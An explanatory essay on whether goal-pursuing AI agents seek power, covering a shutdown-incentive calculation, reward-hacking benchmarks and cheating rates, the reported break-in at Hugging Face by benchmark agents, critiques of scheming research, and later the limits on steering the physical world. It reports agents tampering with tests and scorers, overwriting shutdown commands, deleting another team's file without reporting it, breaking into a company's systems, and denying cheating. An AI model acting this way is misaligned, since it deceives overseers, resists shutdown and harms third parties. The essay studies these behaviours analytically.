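| Change its own time limit as well | Give itself longer to finish |

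The objective is the same in every row. Whether an agent takes a step also depends on whether it can recognise that the step helps, what it would give up by taking the step, and what else its training rewarded.

An agent whose only goal is to finish a task can also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. If it always finishes when left alone and can't affect the switch, it will score 0.9 on average. Now suppose it can disable the switch but loses 0.05 points for the time this takes. Disabling the switch raises its average to 0.95, so an agent that maximises its score will do it. If it loses 0.2 points instead, disabling the switch lowers its average to 0.8, so it will leave the switch alone. The developer could also remove the incentive by giving the agent a full point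 for stopping when asked.

Restricting the available actions is therefore a safeguard, and in Go it is a complete one. It is much harder to apply to an agent that writes text, because text can be a command to a computer or a request to a person. For example, a coding agent without permission to rent a server can still email someone who has permission and ask them to rent one.

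## Have AI systems taken means that nobody asked for?

AI agents quite often take steps that nobody asked for, including some that their instructions forbid. Most documented cases are reward hacking in tests, where an agent cheats to get its work accepted. But in July 2026, agents pursuing a benchmark score broke into a real company's systems. Researchers disagree about why agents do such things and whether these cases reveal anything like the power-seeking that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

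### Cheating on coding tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code, or by accessing an existing solution. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear, so careless wording is unlikely to explain all of this behavior.

Such cases are hard to count because a person or another model usually has to read what the agent did and judge it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids that step by planting shortcuts in coding tasks and automatically detecting whether an agent takes them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses shortcuts that resemble ones found in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data.

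The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

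| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The average also doesn't show in which scenarios a model cheats. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 percent of its runs in every scenario.

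The strongest models cheated least in this table, so cheating does not simply grow with ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes a similar conclusion from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that training techniques substantially affect cheating. OpenAI's record fits this. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, than by any public model it had previously evaluated. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable, but developers seem able to reduce cheating a lot, or at least the kinds of cheating that these tests detect.

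### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Language models told to beat a chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of such experiments, also describes one in which models had to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

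Experiments on finished models can't show which part of training produced the behaviour. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, because it strengthens whatever raises the score. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released saved copies, called checkpoints, from many points in its training. The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers are checked automatically.

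The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 written scenarios. These test whether a model shows any of six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as positive.

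| Checkpoint | Positive responses |
| --- | --- |
| After imitation | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 (22.4%) |
| Final model | 9 of 76 (11.8%) |

Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios went from positive to negative and three went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. Preliminary results for a larger version of the model also show a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

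The early rise is much less certain than the later fall. Most of it happened during preference training, and the count at step 200 was only six scenarios higher than when reinforcement learning began. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 percent of the final model's responses but on only 55 percent at step 200. The fall may also be an artifact of the 1,024-token cap on responses. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so some later responses may have been cut off before they reached anything the judge could count.

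The study also measures what the model writes about imagined situations, not what it does when a forbidden step would work. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that all training on checkable tasks makes a model seek power. Writing about evading shutdown doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, so there was little reason for this training to encourage it. Training that rewards cheating may have a different effect. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

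### From a test to a company's systems

Much of the evidence from outside laboratories consists of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43 percent involve "overeagerness", 17 percent destructive actions and 6 percent reward hacking. The collectors rate 41 percent of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody verified the reports or counted the times that agents behaved well, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. It does suggest that unrequested steps are a familiar nuisance in ordinary use.

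In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and concludes that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment for the assessment but depended on OpenAI for access to the records.

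The objective was a score in a test that did not involve Hugging Face. The company's systems were useful to the agents only as a means to that score. AlphaGo Zero's moves affect only the board, but these agents could affect anything their commands reached, which turned out to be far more than the evaluators intended. A test environment is therefore closed only if the restrictions on the agent's actions work.

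Access to another organisation's computers is a modest form of power in Tarsney's sense, because it widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. The agents' interest in the scorer is enough to explain why they sought this access, without any separate desire for power or survival. That fits the instrumental convergence argument, but one such step is much less than a general tendency to gather power.

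The agents had these effects entirely through computers. Software responds quickly and exactly, a failed command usually does little harm, and agents have trained extensively on tasks that involve writing commands. The incident created work for people at a real company, but it is little evidence that the same agents could run a machine or a laboratory.

Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

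### Chimpanzees and plot extenders

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers treated such moments as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Researchers had also neglected a more mundane explanation, that the animals signed almost at random until they got food or tickles.

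The review finds similar faults in studies of scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and prompts that push a model toward the behaviour the researchers are looking for. In one experiment, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. A model that then disables an oversight mechanism may only be following instructions.

This objection is strong against staged scenarios, including some of the chess games and a well-known fictional one in which a model blackmailed an employee, but weaker against reward hacking. In 2026 AISI itself looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models did. AISI's researchers used an automated monitor, which they checked against cheating that people had identified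 by hand. They treat the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Hugging Face attack is a single incident, but nobody wrote it as a scenario. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that reinforcement learning often leads systems to exploit badly specified rewards. They mainly doubt claims about hidden goals, which cheating on a test doesn't establish.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, accepts that the incidents happened but interprets them differently. It calls language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever storyline their context has begun and can't recognise when it has become absurd. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and question an instruction that led it to attack a company over a test score. On their view, the Hugging Face incident shows the limits of the agents'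 generality, and an all-powerful AI that carries out a command mindlessly is a contradiction.

Archer and Suhendra seem right that "rogue" is a poor word for what happened. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), likewise says that the agent did what it was asked, and did it by cheating. Their claim of a contradiction is less convincing. KataGo plays far better than any professional and never considers whether a game is worth winning. Archer and Suhendra would answer that Go is a closed world, where no surprise can call the goal into question. But Hugging Face's systems were not a closed world, and the agents still managed to break in while aiming only for the score. An agent evidently doesn't need to reflect on its goal to do damage while pursuing it.

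### Score, imitation or misunderstanding

An agent might cheat because training has strengthened whatever raises its score. It might instead be imitating text, either from its training or from its current context, in which someone cheats. Or it might have misunderstood the task and taken the shortcut to be allowed. Changes to the set-up should affect the cheating differently in each case:

| Cause of the cheating | It should fall most when |
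| --- | --- |
| Pursuit of the score | The shortcut no longer raises the score |
| Imitation | The agent has no examples of cheating to follow |
| Misunderstanding | The instructions clearly forbid the shortcut |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested clearer instructions with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, so misunderstanding could account for at most about three quarters of the cheating. The true share is probably smaller, because a threat of failure would also deter an agent that understood the rules and cared only about its score. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under this prompt. Four models cheated more after a warning, perhaps because it drew attention to the shortcuts.

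Models' explanations of their own cheating are harder to interpret. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often treating the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These rationales make the cheating look like a misunderstanding, but they may leave out its real cause. Summerfield and colleagues point to research in which models that used a hint mentioned it only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Constantin reports that most of the models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked, which would be surprising if they had made an honest mistake.

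The best evidence on imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

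Vaid then changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked "accepted", but most also copied one marked "rejected". An agent aiming only for a high score would have little reason to submit something that had just failed, so imitation seems to be a large part of the explanation. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat marked "accepted" cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

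The agents that cheated without an example to copy are harder to explain. They may have been pursuing a high score, or they may have been imitating cheats described in their training text. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text and tasks, reward cheating in only one copy, and then give both new tasks with clear rules and no examples. If only the rewarded copy cheated, the reward would be responsible, whereas similar rates of cheating in both would suggest that the text was. Researchers could also block a successful cheat partway through a task. An agent pursuing the score should look for another way to raise it, while one that was only imitating would be more likely to repeat the cheat that no longer worked.

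## What makes the physical world harder to steer than a game or a proof?

A computer can run Go games, programs and formal proofs quickly, score each attempt automatically and start again after a failure. Robots and businesses usually lack some of these advantages:

| Condition | Go | Code | Formal proof | Robot | Business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rules | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No: friction, wear and soft objects are hard to model | No |
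| Full observation | Yes | Partly: the agent sees what it opens or runs | Yes | No: cameras miss what is hidden or inside | No: rivals' plans and customers' reasons are hidden |
| Cheap retries | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only in a simulator | Rarely |
| Fast feedback | Minutes per game | Seconds to hours | Usually seconds | Fast for a grasp, slow for wear | Often months |
| Reliable verifier | Yes | Partly: tests check examples | Yes, for the formal statement | Sometimes: a sensor can confirm simple results | Rarely: profit has many causes |
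| Reversible mistakes | Not in a match, but always in practice | Usually, with saved versions | Yes | Often not | Often not |

The table describes typical cases, and conditions vary widely within each column. A robot that picks identical parts off a factory belt has a good view of its task and a sensor that confirms each success, so its situation is closer to Go than an unfamiliar kitchen is for a robot tidying it. A coding agent working on a live payment system has fewer advantages than the table suggests, because a mistake could send money to the wrong people.

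These differences create four difficulties: practice takes too long, models of the world are inexact, small mistakes compound, and some systems are chaotic. Engineers have a partial solution to each.

### Practice takes too long

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games in 40 days, or about 30,000 an hour. A robot learning to load a dishwasher might manage one attempt an hour, including the time someone takes to put the dishes back. If it needed as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero played games, it would take about 3,300 years, working day and night. Even 4.9 million attempts, the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, would take about 560 years.

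One way to finish sooner is to use many robots that share what they learn. A thousand robots would finish the 29 million attempts in 3.3 years, and about 30,000 would match AlphaGo Zero's pace. That is a very large number for laboratory robots, though a small one for cars. The other way is to simulate the attempts. If one processor can simulate an attempt in a second, 1,000 processors could finish all 29 million in about eight hours.

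The 3,300-year figure also applies only to a robot that starts with no skill and learns entirely by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did. That method would take far too long on a single physical robot, but a robot that begins by imitating people may need far fewer attempts.

However, running trials in parallel doesn't shorten any one of them. If a treatment takes six months to show an effect, a laboratory can test 1,000 versions at once, but it still has to wait six months before using the results to design the next 1,000. That allows only 20 rounds in ten years. Some things also can't be tested in parallel. A business can try 1,000 advertisements at the same time, but it can't run parallel experiments on its reputation, because it has only one.

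### Models of the world are inexact

The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator. A kitchen simulator has to approximate how slippery a wet plate is, and a policy that relies on a wrong estimate may drop real plates. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance on real hardware the sim-to-real gap.

A result called the simulation lemma limits how misleading an inexact model can be. Imagine running the same policy for H steps in the real environment and in the model, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The model has the rewards right, but at every step it misplaces up to a share δ of the probability of what happens next. For example, if a plate slips 3 percent of the time and the model puts the chance at 2 percent, δ is 0.01. The model's forecast of the total reward is then wrong by at most:

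δ × H × (H − 1) ÷ 2

The limit is proportional to the one-step error, δ, and grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon (the number of steps). It grows this fast because one wrong turn can spoil every later reward. In a 100-step task, a wrong turn at the first step puts 99 later rewards at risk, one at the second puts 98, and so on. With δ at 0.01, the forecast can be off by 0.45 points out of 10 over 10 steps, but by 49.5 out of 100 over 100 steps.

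Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. They prove that the error is at most:

H − (1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ) ÷ δ

For the 100-step task this gives 36.6 points instead of 49.5, and a simple example reaches that limit exactly. Suppose a robot earns a point for each second that it holds a tray. In the simulator it never drops the tray, but in reality it has a 1 percent chance of dropping it after each second and can't pick it up again. Over 100 seconds, the simulator predicts 100 points, while the real average is 63.4, a difference of 36.6.

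Choosing a policy in the simulator adds to the problem. Lobel and Parr note that the policy that scores best in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the lemma's limit. Training also tends to favour policies that score well because of the simulator's mistakes, much as AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited loose scoring code.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the lemma's growth quadratic, while *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it linear and the best one can hope for in general. Both descriptions fit the example. Going from 10 steps to 100 raises the figure from 0.45 to 49.5 points, which is roughly quadratic, but from 4.5 to 49.5 percent of the maximum, which is roughly linear. The note suggests that when learned models do worse than this in practice, the cause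 is the one-step error. Engineers often train a model to keep its predicted next state close to the real one, whereas the lemma requires accurate probabilities. Two predicted positions for a cup at the edge of a table may differ by only a millimetre, even though the cup would fall from one and not the other.

The main way to deal with model error is to replan. The controller uses its model to plan several steps ahead, takes only the first step, observes the result and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. A car that pulls one degree to the left will drift about 1.7 metres over 100 metres if the driver's eyes are shut. If the driver opens their eyes every 10 metres and steers back to the centre of the lane, the car is never more than about 17 centimetres off, even if the driver doesn't know why it pulls to the left.

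*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says that this kind of control often succeeds even with inaccurate models. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) gives a reason, at least for the systems it analyses. The effect of a prediction's errors on the controller's next action shrinks exponentially the further ahead the prediction looks. When predictions are poor, the controller does better to plan over a shorter period.

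Replanning takes computing time, so engineers would like to do it less often. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty for continuing with an old plan can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5, ten steps multiply it by about 58. The method replans when the robot has strayed from the predicted path, and allows less straying where small movements have large effects. For instance, a robot arm opening a door replans more often near the hinge, where a small movement of the hand turns the door a long way.

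On a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials and used the model less than a fifth as often as replanning at every step, which succeeded in 34 of 50. The difference in success is too small to mean much. Even when it replanned at every step, the arm failed in about three in ten trials, so frequent replanning did not make it reliable.

### Small mistakes compound

If each step of a task succeeds 99 percent of the time and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it is about 90 percent. An improvement that would hardly show up in a test of single steps can therefore make a long task succeed most of the time instead of failing.

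Most AI benchmarks measure whether a model can solve hard problems, not whether it solves easy ones every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and on the strictest measure a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on repeated attempts.

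| Measure | Five best models |
| --- | --- |
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| Families solved when any success in four tries counts | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |

These models could evidently solve every family of questions but didn't do so every time. The questions are harder for AI than a random sample of easy ones, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Each question also stands alone, so the exam doesn't measure how often an agent would fail over a long task.

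The results show that the errors are not independent. Assuming four attempts at each of the four variants, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. With independent errors and 97 percent accuracy, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent, of the families. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. A model could therefore do better than its average accuracy suggests on a task made up of steps it handles well, and much worse if the task includes a step it tends to get wrong.

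For robots, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31 percent involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. A robot has to work out from an image where the cups are and how many there are, whereas a Go program receives the exact position of every stone and a coding agent the exact text of a file.

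Multiplying success rates assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. The agents that translated Bun could finish despite thousands of errors because the compiler reported them.

Physical errors are often easy to notice too. A gripper that misses a cup closes on air, and a pressure sensor can detect that at once, so the robot can try again. But if a laboratory robot adds the wrong clear liquid to a flask, the mixture may look normal for hours, and every later step is wasted. If the robot drops the flask, it will detect the error immediately but can't undo it. So the important error rate counts only the mistakes that an agent misses or can't repair, and it depends on the environment as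 well as the agent.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that agents' accuracy has risen steadily while their reliability has improved only slowly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 24 months of models, shows moderate gains in highly structured environments but barely any on open-ended tasks. Tasks in homes and businesses are closer to the open-ended kind, so better benchmark scores in code or mathematics may be weak evidence of how dependable an agent would be there.

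### Chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially until they change the whole outcome. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would then extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors would need about ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to reach the same size. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about 40 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in whole weather systems. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* puts the limit of weather forecasting at two weeks.

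Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. No amount of intelligence can remove this limit, because the missing information has to come from measurement rather than reasoning. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would impose such limits on prediction even for an AI system with unlimited computing power.

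Heninger also concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play pinball, since a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a consistently good strategy. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the calculation doesn't include a player, so it can't show a limit on playing skill. The objection is right about the calculation. A real player can catch the ball on a flipper and hold it there, which removes most of the uncertainty that the earlier bounces created. Even a skilled player can't make the ball follow a chosen path through 12 bounces, but they don't need to do that to get a high score.

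A stick balanced on a hand shows the difference between predicting and controlling. If we simplify by assuming that its tilt doubles every fifth of a second, a tilt of 0.1 degrees grows past 90 degrees within ten doublings, so the stick falls within two seconds if the hand stays still. But if a controller measures the tilt to within 0.1 degrees every fifth of a second and moves the hand to cancel the measured tilt, the remaining error of up to 0.1 degrees grows to at most 0.2 degrees before the next correction. The stick then stays up indefinitely, and the controller never has to predict more than a fifth of a second ahead.

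Chaotic systems allow something similar. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating paths, or orbits. The system never stays on one for long, because any small disturbance pushes it away, but it keeps wandering back near them. Their method has these steps:

1. Record measurements of the system and use them to find some of the orbits.
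2. Choose the orbit with the most useful behaviour, and measure how deviations from it grow and how a small turn of some control, such as a voltage, shifts it.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the chosen orbit.
4. On each pass, adjust the control slightly to cancel the part of the deviation that would grow. The rest shrinks by itself.

The method needs only measurements of the system, not its equations. Ott and colleagues tested it in a numerical simulation, and later in 1990 experimenters used it to switch a physical system between two orbits at will. Ott and colleagues also point out that chaos can help a controller, because small adjustments can select among many different behaviours in a chaotic system but only slightly change the motion of a system that repeats the same stable motion.

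Their method has limits. The smaller the permitted adjustments, the longer the controller has to wait for the system to come close enough to the chosen orbit. Random noise can knock the system off that orbit, and the controller then has to wait again. The controller can also choose only among orbits the system already has. *The control of chaos*, a later review, covers the related problem of bringing a chaotic system close to a particular state.

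Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* that short forecasts are enough to control a broad class of simpler systems. Each further step of forecast helps the controller exponentially less, and the forecast length needed to stay close to the best possible result grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from a 100-step task to a 10,000-step one therefore roughly doubles the forecast needed. The proof assumes exact forecasts and a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, so it is only a guide to what happens in a kitchen or a market.

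All these results require a controller that can act on the system, and do so in time. If the person balancing the stick reacts only after three doublings, the tilt has reached 0.8 degrees, and after ten the stick has fallen. A company that learns each quarter how its products sold has a similar problem when its market changes within weeks. A weather forecaster can't change the weather, so better feedback can't produce a dry Saturday three weeks from now.

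A planner can often choose a goal that doesn't depend on the forecast. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking an AI system for plans that avoid relying on unpredictable events. Someone organising an outdoor wedding can hire a tent, and a farmer can install irrigation, without knowing when it will rain. This works when a plan can cover all the likely outcomes at a reasonable cost. It's harder when the uncertainty comes from people trying to make the plan fail. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument from unpredictability concerns contests of that kind (see "Could such steering let an AI system overpower people?").

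## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

AI systems get much of their practice on tasks that a computer can check. Skill transfers when practice on one kind of task improves performance on another. If training on proofs and code also made a system better at running a laboratory or a business, the system would need far fewer attempts to learn those jobs. Without transfer, AI could keep setting records in mathematics while staying mediocre at most other work.

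### Mathematics first, offices later

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who now works on AI safety, thinks something like the second outcome is plausible. His 2025 essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes several years around 2030 in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. "Vastly superhuman" here means that AI could settle within a couple of hours any problem a human mathematician could have solved in ten years. He leaves aside catastrophes and the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

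Hilton's main reason is that answers are easy to check. In board games and video games, where a computer can score attempts quickly, researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman systems. Mathematics has the same advantage, although a system can't get far beyond human level by studying a fixed set of human solutions. Hilton thinks two more ingredients, plus enough scale, would probably be sufficient. One is a way to generate new problems that cover the mathematics people care about and get harder in small steps. The other is a reliable way to translate informal mathematics into formal language. AlphaProof already had early versions of both.

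Judging whether an AI system has run a small business well takes much longer and costs much more. Companies could pay for such feedback, but Hilton thinks that building the means to collect it could easily take two to five years or more. He also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01 percent of world GDP. Even if it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1 percent by 2033. Revenue is a rough guide to the value these companies create, since they capture only part of it.

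In a 2026 follow-up, *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton writes that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman is confident AI will "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what mathematicians do. Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team. The results of 2026 don't clearly meet Hilton's definition yet. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on most of the problems it tried, though some of those may be beyond any mathematician too, and Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis. It's too early to judge the half of the forecast about office work, which runs into the 2030s.

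### Can AI check an argument written in prose?

A commenter on Hilton's essay questioned whether mathematical AI needs formal translation at all, guessing that the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad had learned to check informal proofs. A method that did this reliably might also work for other tasks whose results are fairly easy to check, such as many software tasks. Progress in mathematics would then lead to progress in more of the economy.

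Hilton agreed that formalisation probably hadn't driven the Olympiad results, but suspected the training still depended on known answers, which aren't available above human level. He expected easily checked software work to stay close to mathematics, and vaguer tasks, which make up most of the economy, to lag behind. He added that businesses would probably reorganise many tasks to suit AI, but perhaps slowly.

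*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) supports Hilton's caution. It reports that AI judges of informal proofs are lenient and reward authoritative-looking typesetting over correctness, and that better prompts don't fix this. It proposes translating only the theorem's statement into formal language and having an agent write a formal proof. This works because a program called a kernel can check the formal proof, but no comparable program can check something like a marketing plan.

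OpenAI's October papers are some evidence for the commenter's view, since most had no Lean code and few had to be withdrawn or repaired. Even allowing for errors nobody has found, models can evidently produce many sound proofs without formally checking every step. It is harder to say whether they can also judge proofs well enough to train better models.

### The case that broad ability needs deployment

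Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further than Hilton and denies that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The argument has four steps:

1. **Skill needs practice.** AI models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. Reed takes such gaps as a sign that models become good at what they have practised, not at everything at once. An engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, spends about a week on each one to fix a single observed failure.
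2. **For most tasks, the data to practise on do not exist.** Code on the internet is the finished work itself, but text about raising money or negotiating only describes the work. Reed compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
3. **Simulation cannot supply the missing data.** AI systems shut in a data centre could measure their progress only with benchmarks, which can mislead, as when maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Markets pose a deeper problem, because people reveal what they want by what they buy. That information doesn't exist until someone offers them something.
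4. **Broad ability must therefore come from deployment.** AI companies would have to put their systems to work in the real economy, or build parts of that economy themselves, and either would take years.

Reed's third step is much stronger for markets than for physical tasks. The way a cup falls doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a simulator can predict it roughly before any robot enters a kitchen. The second step also treats data as either relevant or absent, when much of it may be partly relevant. Lawyers' emails, for instance, contain parts of many negotiations, though they aren't a record of one.

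### Learning on the job

People often start jobs with no record of how their predecessors did them, and learn as they go. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon be able to do this, there is no point in training them beforehand on individual skills, such as using web browsers and spreadsheets. Reed replies that researchers couldn't develop such a learning method inside a data centre, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

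AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because a training method from Go also worked for chess and shogi. But all three games have exact rules and allow plentiful practice, so this shows only that a learning method can carry over between very similar environments.

Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, could greatly reduce the amount of deployment needed, though Reed is right that it can't help where there are no relevant data at all. Suppose a system needs 10,000 attempts at a job that takes a day. A hundred copies working at once would take 100 days. If the system needed only 100 attempts, they would finish in one day. Copies would help much less if each attempt depended on the result of the last. So Reed could be right that broad ability requires contact with the world but wrong that acquiring it will be slow.

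### One ability or many?

Reed also rejects the idea that AI systems improve by accumulating a single general ability. Benchmark scores seem to contradict Reed, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Factor analysis measures this pattern by looking for a few hidden quantities that would explain why the scores rise and fall together.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, including four "economic" ones that imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. In the 96 model configurations that had all twelve scores, the main factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation the benchmarks share. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. An average of the other eleven benchmarks explained about 77 percent of the variation in a held-out economic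 score, and a version with three factors explained about 81 percent, but the eleven included the other three economic benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

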